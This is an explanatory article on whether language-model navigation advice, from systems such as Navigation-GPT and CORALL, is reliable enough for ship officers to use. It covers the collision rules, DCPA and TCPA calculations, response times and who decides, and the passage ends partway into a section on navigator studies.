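# Language models as advisers to ship's officers: when written navigation advice is reliable enough to use

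## Ship navigation, the collision rules and advice from a language model

A large language model is an AI system that is trained on text and writes replies to text and, in some versions, images. Researchers have begun to connect such models to the data a ship collects about surrounding traffic, so that the models can write navigation advice. *Navigation-GPT* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the intended advice. Another ship lies directly ahead and there is a risk of collision, so the advice is to turn right onto a heading of 294 degrees and keep watching the other vessel. The reader would be the officer of the watch, the qualified officer in charge of navigating the ship during a shift on the bridge. This officer already has a lot of other information to work with.

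### The officer and the instruments

The international code on watchkeeping, which the Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *Watchkeeping Standards* (2013) reproduces, makes the officer of the watch the representative of the master (the captain). The officer has primary responsibility at all times for safe navigation and for obeying the collision rules. They must take frequent and accurate compass bearings of approaching ships, know the limits of every instrument on the bridge, and call the master if the traffic causes concern or they are in any doubt. In daylight, when conditions are easy enough, the officer may also be the only look-out, so nobody is watching the sea while the officer reads a screen.

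The officer's first source of information is the view from the window, which shows which way another ship is pointing, what lights it has on, and whether small boats or fishing gear lie in the way. Radar can miss small craft, but it measures distance well and works at night and in fog. On larger ships, software tracks each radar echo over time and calculates the other vessel's course and speed. *MGN 379 (M+F) Amendment 1*, a British guidance notice on electronic aids, says such a tracker can take up to three minutes to reach full accuracy, and warns watchkeepers to be cautious about the apparent precision of digital readouts. The tracker also needs time to register a turn by the other ship.

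AIS is the radio system by which ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed. It lets the officer put names to radar echoes and sometimes reveals a ship that radar cannot detect, but it has serious gaps. The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 324 (M+F) Amendment 2* (2022) points out that leisure craft, fishing vessels and warships may not carry AIS, that a master may switch it off, and that faulty data on one ship produce misleading displays on others. AIS also reports movement over the ground, whereas applying the collision rules requires movement through the water. The agency therefore wants officers to base collision decisions primarily on their own sight and radar. AIS data are already names and numbers, which probably makes them the easiest of these sources to feed to a language model, so their gaps also matter for written advice.

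The last of the main instruments is ECDIS, the electronic chart display, which shows the ship's position against depths and hazards. A turn that avoids another ship can still put your own on a sandbank, and only the chart shows that danger.

### Distance and time at the closest point

Two numbers, DCPA and TCPA, summarize most of what the instruments show about the danger from another ship. Navigators distinguish own ship, here the ship that receives the advice, from a target ship, which it may have to avoid. DCPA is the distance between the two at their closest point of approach if both keep their course and speed. TCPA is the time until they reach that point.

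To calculate them, let **r** be the position of the target ship relative to own ship, and **v** its relative velocity, meaning the target's velocity minus own ship's. After a time t the target lies at **r** + **v**t. The square of the distance is then |**r**|² + 2t(**r**·**v**) + t²|**v**|², where **r**·**v** is the dot product (multiply the matching components and add). This is smallest where its derivative with respect to t is zero, which gives:

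TCPA = −(**r**·**v**) / |**v**|²

DCPA = |**r** + **v**·TCPA|

A negative TCPA means the ships have passed their closest point and are moving apart. If both ships have the same course and speed, **v** is zero and TCPA is undefined, because the distance between them never changes.

In a head-on meeting, for example, own ship is heading north at 15 knots and the target, 6 nautical miles ahead, is heading south at 15 knots. (A knot is one nautical mile, or 1,852 metres, per hour.) With east as the first component and north as the second, **r** is (0, 6) and **v** is (0, −30). The dot product is −180 and |**v**|² is 900, so TCPA is 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, and DCPA is zero. If the target were half a nautical mile further east, TCPA would still be 12 minutes, but DCPA would be half a nautical mile.

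Small errors matter here. If the target is again dead ahead but the course used in the calculation is two degrees out, the calculated DCPA is about a tenth of a mile when the true value is zero. That is less than the length of a large tanker. *MGN 379* specifically warns that when ships are on nearly opposite courses, a slight error in own ship's heading or speed data can give a dangerously wrong idea of the other ship's true course.

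The same formulas let anyone check the numbers in written advice. In the example from Ma and colleagues, own ship is making 4.2 knots on a heading of 269.6 degrees. The target is making 5.2 knots on 87.6 degrees and lies 2,725.6 metres away, almost straight ahead. The text gives a DCPA of 0.1 nautical miles and a TCPA of 11.1 minutes. The formulas give a DCPA of 0.09 nautical miles, which agrees with the text, but a TCPA of only 9.4 minutes. The example does not explain the difference. The turn to starboard (to the right) is still correct, but an officer who believed the text would overestimate the time left by more than a minute and a half. The example is training data with the 11.1 minutes already in its input, so it teaches a model to repeat that figure.

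### The rules that decide who moves

The COLREGs, the 1972 international rules for preventing collisions at sea, set out which ship should get out of the way, which DCPA and TCPA do not show. There are 41 rules, according to the summary on the *COLREG* page of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, and many concern lights, shapes and sound signals. Nine matter most in advice about avoiding a collision. The U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland* and the Government of Canada's *Collision Regulations* print these nine in full, with only trivial differences in the international wording.

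Rules 5, 7 and 8 apply in any visibility. Under Rule 5, every ship must keep a proper look-out at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means" that suit the circumstances. A language model could perhaps count as one of the available means, but it cannot replace sight and hearing.

Rule 7 concerns the risk of collision. If there is any doubt about whether a risk exists, the officer must assume it does. A compass bearing that hardly changes as the other ship approaches is a sign of risk, but at close range, or near a very large ship, there may be a risk even when the bearing does change. The rule also forbids assumptions "on the basis of scanty information, especially scanty radar information", and the IMO's current edition, *COLREG* (2026), keeps this wording. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency thinks that an officer who relies too heavily on AIS could breach the rule.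 An officer who relies on advice written from AIS data alone seems no less likely to breach it.

Under Rule 8, action to avoid a collision must, circumstances permitting, be "positive, made in ample time", and any change of course or speed must be large enough for the other ship to notice by eye or on radar. A string of small changes is bad practice. The ships must pass at a safe distance, and the officer must keep checking that the action is working until the other ship is finally past and clear. The officer may also slow or stop the ship, and is sometimes required to do so.

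The collision rules use phrases such as "ample time" and "safe distance" without giving numbers. *CORALL*, by Agyei, Sarhadi and Naeem, says the meaning of these phrases depends on the ship and the conditions, which is why programmers have struggled to turn the rules into software. The paper presents this as a reason to try a language model, which can work with vague language without fixed thresholds. But the lack of sharp thresholds also makes it harder to say whether a given piece of advice was right.

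Which ship must keep clear depends on how the ships meet. Rules 13, 14 and 15 apply only to ships in sight of one another, which means that one can be seen from the other by eye, not just detected by radar.

| Situation | How to recognise it | What the ships must do |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking (Rule 13) | One ship comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind the beam, the line straight out from the other ship's side | The overtaking ship keeps clear until it is finally past |
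| Head-on (Rule 14) | Two power-driven ships meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses, with a risk of collision | Each turns to starboard, so that they pass port side to port side (left to left) |
| Crossing (Rule 15) | The courses of two power-driven ships cross, with a risk of collision | The ship that has the other on its own starboard side keeps clear and, if it can, avoids crossing ahead |
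| Restricted visibility (Rule 19) | The ships are not in sight of one another, in or near fog, heavy rain or the like | A ship that detects another by radar alone works out whether there is a risk and, if so, takes avoiding action in ample time |

An officer who is unsure whether their ship is overtaking another must assume that it is. The same applies when they are unsure whether an encounter is head-on.

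In overtaking and crossing, one vessel is the give-way ship, which must keep clear, and the other is the stand-on ship. Rule 16 requires the give-way ship to act early and substantially. Under Rule 17, the stand-on ship's duty changes as the ships get closer. At first it must keep its course and speed. Once it becomes apparent that the give-way ship is not taking proper action, the stand-on ship may manoeuvre. When the two are so close that the give-way ship can no longer prevent a collision alone, the stand-on ship must do whatever will best help to avoid it. If it uses the earlier permission to manoeuvre in a crossing, it should avoid turning to port for a ship on its own port side if it can. So "hold your course" can be correct advice at one moment and bad advice a few minutes later, even if the other ship's bearing has barely changed.

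In fog, Rule 19 applies, and there is no give-way or stand-on ship. Each ship has to act if there is a risk of collision. As far as possible, neither should turn to port for a ship forward of the beam (unless it is overtaking that ship) or turn towards a ship alongside or behind. A ship that hears a fog signal apparently from ahead must slow to the minimum speed at which it can still steer, unless the officer has established that there is no risk of collision. If a target on the port bow is on a crossing course with a DCPA close to zero, own ship stands on in clear weather, at least initially, but must act in fog. The radar picture can be identical in both cases, so a model that receives only radar and AIS data can't tell which rule applies because it doesn't know the visibility.

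### What the model would do, and the claim for it

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a language model cannot perceive the ship's surroundings and can hallucinate, producing false statements in the same fluent prose as true ones. It must get all its information about the traffic from other equipment, and in their system, Navigation-GPT, ordinary software calculates DCPA and TCPA. They also concede that conventional programs could handle the standard encounters, perhaps more efficiently. They justify using a language model by pointing to situations that nobody programmed in advance, such as fishing nets suddenly appearing on the side to which the ship was about to turn.

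Crew error is another reason to offer advice. Ma and colleagues cite a figure of 75 percent for collisions that stem from the crew's wrong decisions. A written recommendation might help an officer who has misjudged a crossing. It would help less with the causes in the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MCA safety spotlight* (2025), which include phones, muted alarms, exhaustion, and too few people on watch. In one of the agency's cases, the watchkeeper had fallen asleep.

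A ship can use a language model in three ways, each relying on the model more than the last. In the first, the model answers the officer's questions, such as which rule covers a ship coming up from astern. In the second, the model recommends a manoeuvre and the officer decides whether to carry it out. Advice used this way is called a decision reference. In the third, the model's decision goes straight to the steering. CORALL works like this in simulation, with a language model choosing the action and a separate control layer carrying it out.

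In February 2025, after three simulated head-on encounters, Ma and colleagues wrote that the text from Navigation-GPT "can be directly used as a decision-making reference for the operator". This claim concerns the second arrangement, but the encounters tested the third. The system carried out its own decisions on a simulated tanker, the target ships held their course throughout, and there was no officer to read, doubt or misunderstand the advice. In the first encounter the ships passed 0.16 nautical miles apart, slightly less than the tanker's own length. Even flawless runs would have shown that the system can steer through a head-on meeting, which is some evidence about the quality of its advice but none about how an officer would interpret it.

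Whether the claim holds up depends on three questions.

Three head-on meetings give limited evidence of how often the advice is right, because Rule 14 prescribes the same turn to starboard in all of them. Harder cases include crossings in which the stand-on ship's duty changes, meetings in fog, and traffic with several ships at once.

The second question is whether the officer can tell when the advice is wrong. A system that is right 95 times in 100 is a useful adviser if the five errors are obvious, but if they read exactly like the correct answers, the officer has to check all 100 or accept the five errors. The incorrect figure of 11.1 minutes, for example, looks as plausible as the correct 9.4.

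The third question is whether the officer has time to check the advice. Two ships 6 miles apart and closing at 30 knots will meet in 12 minutes, and Rule 8 requires action well before then. Navigation-GPT took about 15 seconds to produce a decision, during which the ships would close by an eighth of a mile. A general-purpose DeepSeek model in the same role averaged 58 seconds, or nearly half a mile. The officer then has to read the advice, compare it with the radar and the view from the window, and decide what to do, and the ship needs time to turn. If a proper check takes as long as working out the manoeuvre unaided, the advice saves no time and is useful only as a second opinion.

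## How sensor data become a written recommendation

Sensors measure where the ships are and how they are moving. Ordinary software turns the measurements into standard text and calculates DCPA and TCPA. A language model, or a pair of them, then classifies the encounter, chooses an action and writes the recommendation. Errors can enter at the sensors, the conversion to text, the calculation or the language model.

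People on ships already give advice in this form. *Adaptive Training for Nautical Rules of the Road* (2026), a paper on a system for teaching the collision rules, describes how an officer who phones a captain away from the bridge reports the relevant vessels, their positions and motion, the collision risk and a recommended action. The captain usually knows that officer's habits and weak points. An officer who reads machine-written advice needs similar knowledge of the system that produced it.

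### From measurements to text

The advice to turn right onto 294 degrees comes from a record that Ma and colleagues used to train Navigation-GPT. The model's input in that record includes the headings, speeds and distance given in the previous section, as well as a bearing of 355.4 degrees for the target. In operation, radar, AIS and cameras supply such measurements, and a program writes them out in fixed phrases, so the language model always receives them in a familiar form.

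This conversion can go wrong even if every measurement is right. Navigators measure a true bearing clockwise from north and a relative bearing clockwise from the ship's bow. The 355.4 degrees must be a relative bearing, which puts the target 4.6 degrees to the left of the bow. As a true bearing, it would put the target almost due north of a ship that is heading west, and the two would pass about a mile and a half apart without either needing to turn. The record gives only the word "bearing", so the model has to infer which kind it is.

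CORALL, the system by Agyei and colleagues, has a similar problem. One of its prompts describes a head-on encounter with a relative bearing of 180 degrees, which an officer would read as a ship directly astern. The number fits a head-on encounter only if it is the angle between the two ships' headings. The paper also describes the model's time inputs as minutes, but its sample prompts give TCPA in seconds.

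Converting sensor data to text also loses information. The Navigation-GPT record gives the distance to a tenth of a metre, but not the age of the measurement or whether the target's speed came from radar or AIS. If the target has just begun to turn and the radar tracker has not yet registered it, the text will give the old course to the same number of decimal places as a correct one. The model also gets no information about hazards that the standard phrases leave out. To test its response to a fishing net that appeared suddenly, Ma and colleagues added a sentence about the net to the prompt.

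### Two language models and five tools

Navigation-GPT contains two language models from the Qwen2 family. One has 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and runs the whole process. The other has 7 billion and drafts the advice.

The larger model follows a method called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. It writes a brief note on what information it needs, requests a tool (a "tool call"), gets the result back as text, and repeats this until it has enough to answer. The five tools fetch the sensor data, calculate DCPA and TCPA, determine the type of encounter, assess the collision risk, and carry out the avoiding action. The system uses a language model, rather than conventional software, to classify the encounter and choose the action.

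In the example, the two headings differ by 182 degrees and the target is nearly ahead, so the encounter is head-on and Rule 14 requires both ships to turn to starboard. The draft advice names the target, repeats the distance, DCPA and TCPA, and recommends a heading of 294 degrees, which is a turn of 24.4 degrees. The collision rules specify the direction of the turn but not its size, and the record does not show why the recommended heading is 294 degrees rather than, say, 305.

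The smaller model learned to write such drafts through low-rank adaptation, a cheap way to retrain a language model for a special task. A language model consists largely of matrices, which are big tables of numbers. Let W₀ be one of them, with d rows and k columns. Full retraining would change every number in it. Low-rank adaptation leaves W₀ as it is and adds a correction, so that the model uses

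W₀ + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Their product BA has the same size as W₀, but training only has to adjust the numbers in B and A. Ma and colleagues set r, the rank, to 8. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000, B and A together hold 64,000 numbers, against 16 million in W₀. The saving has a price, since a correction of rank 8 can change the matrix only in a limited number of ways. For learning a fixed format and a fairly narrow set of decisions, that may well be enough.

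Ma and colleagues trained two such corrections on data from 500 ships in coastal waters. The first used 5,000 encounter records and took a little over three hours to train on four data-centre processors. It teaches the model to sort encounters into four types: head-on, crossing from starboard at a small angle, crossing from starboard at a large angle, and crossing from port. The four types do not include overtaking, for which the rules set different duties, although Navigation-GPT recognised an overtaking ship in one simulation. The second correction used 150,000 decision records, which experienced captains had refined and checked, and took under eight hours to train. Both corrections are small, so the system can swap one for the other on the same 7-billion-parameter model.

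The larger model then reviews the draft and can overrule it. When own ship met two others, for instance, the model compared their DCPA, TCPA and distance to decide which to avoid first. The review may catch a draft that is wrong for the situation as described, but it is much less likely to catch an error in the description, because both models work from the same text.

### Why ordinary software does the arithmetic

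A language model produces numbers the same way it produces words, by continuing the text with something likely, so its calculations may be correct but are not guaranteed to be. A short program that applies the formulas for DCPA and TCPA gives the same answer every time, runs in a tiny fraction of a second, and is easy to test separately. Ma and colleagues therefore leave these calculations to a tool. Yue, Zhang and Zheng (2025), in *Cooperative collision avoidance decision-making for intelligent ships in intersection waters*, did the same in a system that coordinates several ships through DeepSeek-v3, a general-purpose language model. A small mathematical engine updates the ships' movements and calculates how severely they conflict. The system also looks up navigation rules and earlier cases in a database instead of relying on the model's memory.

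Ma and colleagues tested two general-purpose models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and GPT-4o, without the tools, giving them basic data on encounters with two other ships. DeepSeek at first avoided the other ships in line with the rules, but then it stopped tracking the situation correctly, miscalculated values such as DCPA, and kept manoeuvring unnecessarily. GPT-4o also recommended needless manoeuvres once the danger had passed. When the researchers supplied DCPA and TCPA from the tools, both models avoided the other ships and then headed for their destination again.

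The comparison consists of a few plotted runs, with no count of how often each kind of error occurred. It shows that the missing calculations caused trouble, but not how much including them improves the advice on average. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones make far fewer arithmetic mistakes. Even so, there is little reason to have a language model calculate DCPA when a few lines of code can do it with certainty.

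Language errors still occurred with the tools connected. In one run the description placed a target ship on own ship's port side, but DeepSeek reasoned as if it were to starboard, despite having the correct figures. In a crossing, this mistake swaps the give-way ship and the stand-on ship. GPT-4o also occasionally made false statements. Ma and colleagues describe their own fine-tuned model as free of such errors, but they give no error count for either model. If the advice always had to state which side the target is on, a simple program could check this against the measured bearing and block the advice when the two disagree.

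Ordinary software could also choose the manoeuvre. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a review, describes methods that identify combinations of course and speed that would lead to a collision and help to select one that would not. The language model would then only have to put the result into words. That would remove much of the risk of a wrong turn, but it would also make the system less able to cope with situations that nobody programmed, which is the reason for using a language model.

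### CORALL: a risk score, a short answer and a separate steering layer

CORALL grew out of a simpler version, which Agyei, Sarhadi and Naeem (2024), in *Large Language Model-based Decision-making for COLREGs*, tried on meetings with one other ship. The newer system handles several ships. For each target, ordinary software calculates the range, the relative bearing, DCPA, TCPA and a risk score between 0 and 1. The score is the average of three parts:

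Risk = [f(|DCPA|; 0.2, 0.5) + f(|TCPA|; 1, 4) + f(range; 0.1, 0.3)] / 3

Distances are in nautical miles and TCPA is in minutes. The function f(x; a, b) turns each value into a danger level that falls smoothly from 1 to 0:

| Value of x | f(x; a, b) |
|---|---|
| a or less | 1 |
| from a to the midpoint between a and b | 1 − 2((x − a)/(b − a))² |
| from the midpoint to b | 2((x − b)/(b − a))² |
| b or more | 0 |

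Agyei and colleagues treat a distance at closest point of approach (DCPA) of 0.2 miles or less as fully dangerous and one of 0.5 miles or more as harmless. They chose these thresholds based on maritime practice and trial.

In the head-on meeting from the previous section, two ships are 6 miles apart, closing at 30 knots and due to collide in 12 minutes. DCPA is zero, so the first part of the score is 1. The other two parts are 0 because the TCPA is above 4 minutes and the range is above 0.3 miles. The score is therefore 0.33, and it stays there until the ships are 2 miles apart. It reaches 0.59 at 1 mile and 0.67 at half a mile. An officer who waited for a high score would act far too late to satisfy Rule 8, but the score does help to rank ships that are already close.

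Another weakness is that the formula uses the absolute value of TCPA. If neither ship changes course or speed, a target that passed a minute ago gets the same score as it had a minute before passing. The simple, conventional collision-avoidance program in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) avoids this by treating a ship as a threat only if its TCPA is positive and the distance to it is shrinking. CORALL's language model receives TCPA with its sign but doesn't always use the sign. In one printed example, TCPA is about minus 9 seconds, yet the model identifies a head-on encounter and orders a turn to starboard. The risk scores in the printed examples are also higher than the formula gives.

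The language model is GPT-4.1 nano, a small model that OpenAI runs on its own servers. Its instructions summarize the collision rules. Once a second it receives the figures for each target and a short history of the encounter, which is meant to keep its advice from changing too often. It must answer within 50 tokens (words or parts of words), giving a rule number, an action and an explanation. The answer might cite Rule 15 for a crossing and advise the ship to give way and turn to starboard because a target is close. Unlike Navigation-GPT's advice, the answer doesn't include a new heading, so an officer would still have to decide how far to turn.

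In the tests, no officer made that decision. A separate control layer reduced the model's answer to +1 for a turn to starboard, −1 for a turn to port or 0 for standing on, and discarded the explanation. It then worked out the size of the turn from the target's range and bearing, and combined this with the steering needed to reach the next point on the route.

With the settings in the paper, the control layer gives the model's decision no weight until the target is within half a nautical mile. In the head-on test, the ships closed at 35 knots, so they would cover that half mile in 51 seconds. If the model had recommended a turn to starboard when the target was 3 miles away, the simulated ship would have carried straight on for several minutes, while an officer following the same advice would have turned at once. CORALL's simulated tracks therefore reflect both the advice and the control layer,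 and do not show what would happen if an officer followed the text.

The published design also checks the model's decision for safety and compliance with the rules, but the algorithm printed in the paper goes directly from the model's answer to the steering number without this check. A system that only gives advice would need the check just as much, because advice that names the wrong side or the wrong rule can mislead an officer too.

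### Systems that read cameras, radar images and charts

Navigation-GPT sends its main data to the language model as numbers and words, and CORALL sends all of its data that way. Several systems from late 2025 and 2026 work from images, which can show things that radar tracks and AIS leave out.

Kim and Yoo (2025), in *Structured Prompt-Based Vision–Language Reasoning for Risk Assessment and Navigation Decisions*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model a forward camera image, the boat's speed and a list of the objects in view with their positions in the picture. The model correctly judged whether a scene was dangerous in 60 percent of cases without the list and 75 percent with it. Adding examples and written reasons improved the results further. People had drawn up the lists by hand, so the results are an upper limit for a system that has to detect the objects itself.

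The model can give only three kinds of advice: maintain course and speed, turn, or slow down. It does not give the direction of a turn. Kim and Yoo also added a rule that the model must never advise maintaining course in a dangerous situation. The rule makes the answers look consistent, and it may suit the rivers and canals where the pictures were taken. At sea, it would forbid the correct advice to a stand-on ship early in an encounter.

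*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes Semantic Lookout, which gives the model less freedom. The system is for small vessels under remote supervision. Software finds the open water in a camera image, draws a set of numbered paths within it, and asks the model to pick one or keep the boat where it is, so the model can't invent a course across a quay. The boat follows the chosen path until a human operator takes over. The operator also sees the model's reasons.

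Christensen and colleagues focused on cases where the meaning of an object matters, such as a flag that warns of divers. The models often missed that flag. Some answers that missed a hazard still recommended slowing down or keeping clear, which sounds sensible whatever is in the picture. An officer could easily take this advice as proof that the system had detected the danger. The models were also better at describing a scene than at acting on it. Even the best picked a path that human judges found acceptable in only about two thirds of 40 harbour scenes.

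Researchers at Texas A&M University are developing Smart-Sea, which combines raw radar images with machine learning. The Maritime Executive's *Texas A&M Researchers Develop "Smart" Collision-Avoidance System* (2026) reports that the system gives seafarers real-time guidance on how and when to manoeuvre. The guidance appears visually on a dashboard, which may be quicker to take in than a paragraph of text.

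Charts are harder for language models to read. *ENC-QA* (Pyo, Arndt and colleagues, 2026) tested ten freely available models on pictures of electronic charts. When the models had to give the exact meaning of a single chart symbol, none got even 1 percent right. They often recognised a buoy but not its type, which tells a navigator where it is safe to pass.

In another of their tests, the models had to judge whether a change to a chart mattered for safety. They were right 57.5 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. When the researchers added the relevant facts as text, including what the objects were and where they lay, accuracy rose to 81.0 percent. When they added a true but irrelevant fact, it fell to 49.7 percent. ECDIS normally stores the chart as structured data, so a model usually doesn't need to read the picture. Software can extract the depths and hazards near the proposed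 course and write them out, but it has to select them carefully because listing every charted object in the prompt could make the advice worse.

### Response times, and where the model runs

The traffic keeps moving while the model works. This table converts response times into the distance that two ships cover at a closing speed of 30 knots:

| System | Where the language model ran | Response time | Distance closed at 30 knots |
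|---|---|---|---|
| CORALL, with GPT-4.1 nano | Cloud | 0.64 s on average | 0.005 nautical miles (10 metres) |
| Semantic Lookout, with GPT-4.1 | Cloud | 5.7 s on average | 0.05 nautical miles |
| Navigation-GPT | Four data-centre processors | About 15 s | 0.13 nautical miles |
| Semantic Lookout in a sea trial, with GPT-5 | Cloud | About 30 s | 0.25 nautical miles |
| Navigation-GPT, with DeepSeek drafting the advice | Four data-centre processors | 58 s on average | 0.48 nautical miles |

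These systems do different amounts of work, so the table does not rank the models. CORALL makes a single request to a small model and gets a very short answer. DeepSeek writes out a long chain of reasoning before giving a recommendation, so it took nearly four times as long as the fine-tuned model. Longer reasoning did not always help. In the harbour scenes, GPT-5 described the hazards no better in 59 seconds at its highest setting than it did in 30 seconds.

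A delay also makes the advice out of date. If the text gives a TCPA of 4 minutes and took 58 seconds to produce, only about 3 minutes remain when the officer starts to read. The advice should show when its measurements were taken, and the display should keep updating DCPA and TCPA separately from the text.

Kim and Yoo shortened the wait by fixing the order of the output. The model writes the danger level and the action first, in a handful of tokens, then the reason, then the list of objects. A display could show the action while the model is still writing the rest. The drawback is that the action is already fixed when the model starts on the reason, so the reason may only justify the decision rather than serve as a check that could have changed it.

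Cloud models are often more capable than those that fit on a ship, but they need a connection. Kim and Yoo argue that ships cannot count on stable internet access, and that delays and data costs make cloud models impractical for avoiding collisions. Ma and colleagues object to GPT-4o because it runs only online. In CORALL's tests on land, the control software ran on a small computer of the kind a vessel could carry, but the language model remained on OpenAI's servers, and some answers took more than a second because of the network and server load. The average of 0.64 seconds therefore does not show that the model can run on board. Agyei and colleagues expect a local model to be considerably faster, but they did not test one. A local model could also be slower, because a small onboard computer has far less processing power than a data centre.

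Memory also limits the choice of model. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the 72-billion-parameter model in Navigation-GPT takes up 144 gigabytes, nearly all the memory of the four 40-gigabyte processors that Ma and colleagues used. A 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14 gigabytes and fits on the 32-gigabyte board that Kim and Yoo chose, which draws at most 60 watts. Their results with the object list suggest that a model this small depends more heavily on other software for information about what is around the ship.

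Christensen and colleagues propose combining a small, fast monitor with a slower model. The monitor checks the camera images continuously and calls the slower model only when something looks unusual. This saves time and data, but the monitor can miss a hazard, and the slower model still needs a connection just when the situation is difficult. If the connection fails, the screen should show that no current advice is available. Otherwise the last recommendation stays in view, and an officer could follow it several minutes after it stopped being right.

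## What to ask the adviser, and who decides

A wrong answer from a language model does little harm if the officer has time to find the mistake, and that time depends on the question. An officer can look up a rule before the ship leaves port, but may have to decide within minutes whether to follow a recommended heading. A shipping company should therefore approve or reject each use separately, rather than the adviser as a whole.

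### Five uses, from easiest to hardest to check

This table ranks five uses for a merchant ship in open water. The times are rough estimates and are shorter in narrow channels or at high speed.

| Use | Time available | Cost of an error | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a rule | Hours, if the officer asks in advance | Small, if the officer then reads the rule | Open the COLREGs at the rule the model names |
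| Drafting a passage plan | Hours or days | Grounding, if the error survives every check | Plot the route on the chart, compare it with depths and hazards, and have the master approve it |
| Summarising traffic | A few minutes | The officer overlooks a ship or looks for it on the wrong side | Compare the text with the radar and the view from the window, then search for ships the text leaves out |
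| Listing possible manoeuvres | Up to about 20 minutes | The list lacks the safest option or includes a dangerous one | Try each manoeuvre on the radar and check the depth of water |
| Recommending one heading | Up to about 20 minutes, often much less | Collision or grounding | Try the heading on the radar, check the depth, and compare it with at least one alternative |

Finding a rule comes first because the officer can check the answer against the rule's text. The answer is much harder to check if the officer asks which rule applies to the ship on the port bow, because the model then has to classify the encounter, and its answer depends on the traffic data.

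A bad passage plan can do more damage than a misquoted rule, but it also goes through more checks. Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, the master should verify and approve the plan before the system uses it, even on a ship that plans its own voyage. The master has to check the plan against the chart itself, because the models that Pyo and colleagues tested read chart symbols badly.

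A traffic summary is hard to check for omissions. An officer can find each ship it lists on the radar in seconds, but a missing ship is the more dangerous error. To find one, the officer has to go through the whole radar picture and look outside, which is most of the work the summary was supposed to save.

An officer can check a recommended manoeuvre with the radar tracker's trial function, which simulates a change of own ship's course or speed against all tracked targets. One heading takes less time to try than four, so a single recommendation is quicker to check than a list. But the trial only shows whether the heading is safe if the other ships hold their course. It doesn't show whether slowing down would have been better. A single recommendation doesn't prompt the officer to consider that, whereas a list at least shows the alternatives.

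The 20 minutes in the table come from an analysis of AIS data from Norwegian waters, cited in *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation* (Weber, Aylward and colleagues, 2022). Ships began to avoid each other, on average, 18 to 20 minutes before their closest point of approach, though individual times varied widely.

### Advice without a deadline

The Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines monitors its ships around the world from a centre on land. According to MarineLink's *MOL, IBM Japan Launch AI Platform for Vessel Operations* (2026), the centre began using a new platform on 1 July 2026. The platform combines weather, sea conditions, ship data and geopolitical information, which staff previously had to collect from separate sources. An AI assistant compares current information with records of past voyages and identifies risks to individual ships, so that staff can decide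 what to deal with first.

If the assistant wrongly flags a storm, the staff can check the forecast and lose only a few minutes. A missed risk is more serious, because people who work from a list of warnings have little reason to look at a ship that isn't on it. The centre can limit this danger by continuing to monitor all ships as usual. The announcement includes no figures for missed or false warnings.

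On a much smaller scale, the boat owner Will Brocklebank built a private assistant to replace his pilot books, the printed guides to harbours and coasts, and described it in Motor Boat & Yachting in July 2026. He linked online data on tides, weather and sea conditions to his own spreadsheet of more than 150 places around the British Isles. According to one entry, the Helford River in Cornwall is a good place to stop except in a brisk south-easterly wind, when the first half mile gets very rough. St Mawes offers better shelter in that wind. Brocklebank can message the assistant to ask whether his plans make sense or where to go if the weather changes.

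Brocklebank can easily check this advice against the spreadsheet, since he wrote the entries himself. The assistant also rates how comfortable a passage will be from the height and period of the waves and the shape of the boat. That calculation is harder for him to check, because he describes himself as a non-coder and had AI tools write the software. He can still compare the rating with how the trip felt, and a wrong rating is more likely to make a trip unpleasant than to cause a collision. He adds that proper passage planning is just as important with the assistant as without it.

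### Why the officer should decide

The first argument for having a model advise rather than steer is that the officer on watch has information the model lacks. They may see a small boat with no AIS, or notice another ship's bow starting to swing before the radar tracker registers the turn. To act on these observations, the officer would have to override software that steers the ship, but they can refuse advice by doing nothing. The officer also has to answer for the result, which gives them a reason to check the advice.

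Autonomous control has an advantage over written advice when the officer isn't paying attention, because an officer who is asleep or looking at a phone won't read the advice. But an alarm can deal with much of this problem without giving the software control of the rudder.

In practice, advice can come very close to control. AIM, a conventional advisory program from Wärtsilä, suggests changes of course or speed. If the officer accepts a new course while the autopilot is following the planned route, the ship turns automatically. The "accept" button then works as a steering command, and an officer who presses it after a quick glance has hardly made a decision. An adviser that only produces text avoids this, because the officer has to set the new heading by hand.

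### What the fishing nets can show

Conventional software such as AIM can also give advice, so the case for a language model needs a separate argument. Ma and colleagues base theirs on unexpected situations, and their main example is the simulation with fishing nets. Navigation-GPT had to avoid two ships, and its smaller model recommended a turn to starboard, where, according to the prompt, a large area of nets had suddenly appeared. The larger model rejected the turn because it would take the ship into the nets, and advised slowing down or stopping, although nobody had programmed a response to nets. In another run, with nets ahead and to starboard, the larger model again rejected the smaller model's recommendation and advised a turn to port.

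A single success shows that the system can use a fact, stated in ordinary words, that its programmers did not anticipate, but it is very weak evidence of how often this works. A system that failed in four out of five such situations would still pass a single test one time in five. Ma and colleagues mention other unexpected scenarios but do not describe them, so there is no success rate to compare with the failures.

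The simulation also skipped detecting the nets. At sea, a camera or a person would have to detect them. An officer who sees the nets already knows not to turn towards them. The model is more likely to help when the information arrives as text that the officer might forget or fail to connect with the current manoeuvre, such as a radio warning received hours earlier.

Slowing down was also an ordinary idea, since Rule 8 names it as a way to avoid a collision. A conventional program could have found the same solution if somebody had marked the nets as a forbidden area, but it cannot work out that area from a written warning. This suggests that the language model could instead turn the warning into an area on the chart, the officer could confirm it, and conventional software could then search for a safe course and speed. That would keep most of the benefit without relying on the language model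 to choose the manoeuvre.

### Nineteen navigators and an advisory tool

Experienced captains judged 500 samples for Ma and colleagues, but no officer used the advice on a bridge. Weber and colleagues studied how navigators use advice from AIM, which is not a language model. AIM shows its suggestions mainly as lines on a chart, with a little text, and calculates them on the assumption that other ships will keep their course and speed. Wärtsilä did not disclose AIM's algorithms in any detail.

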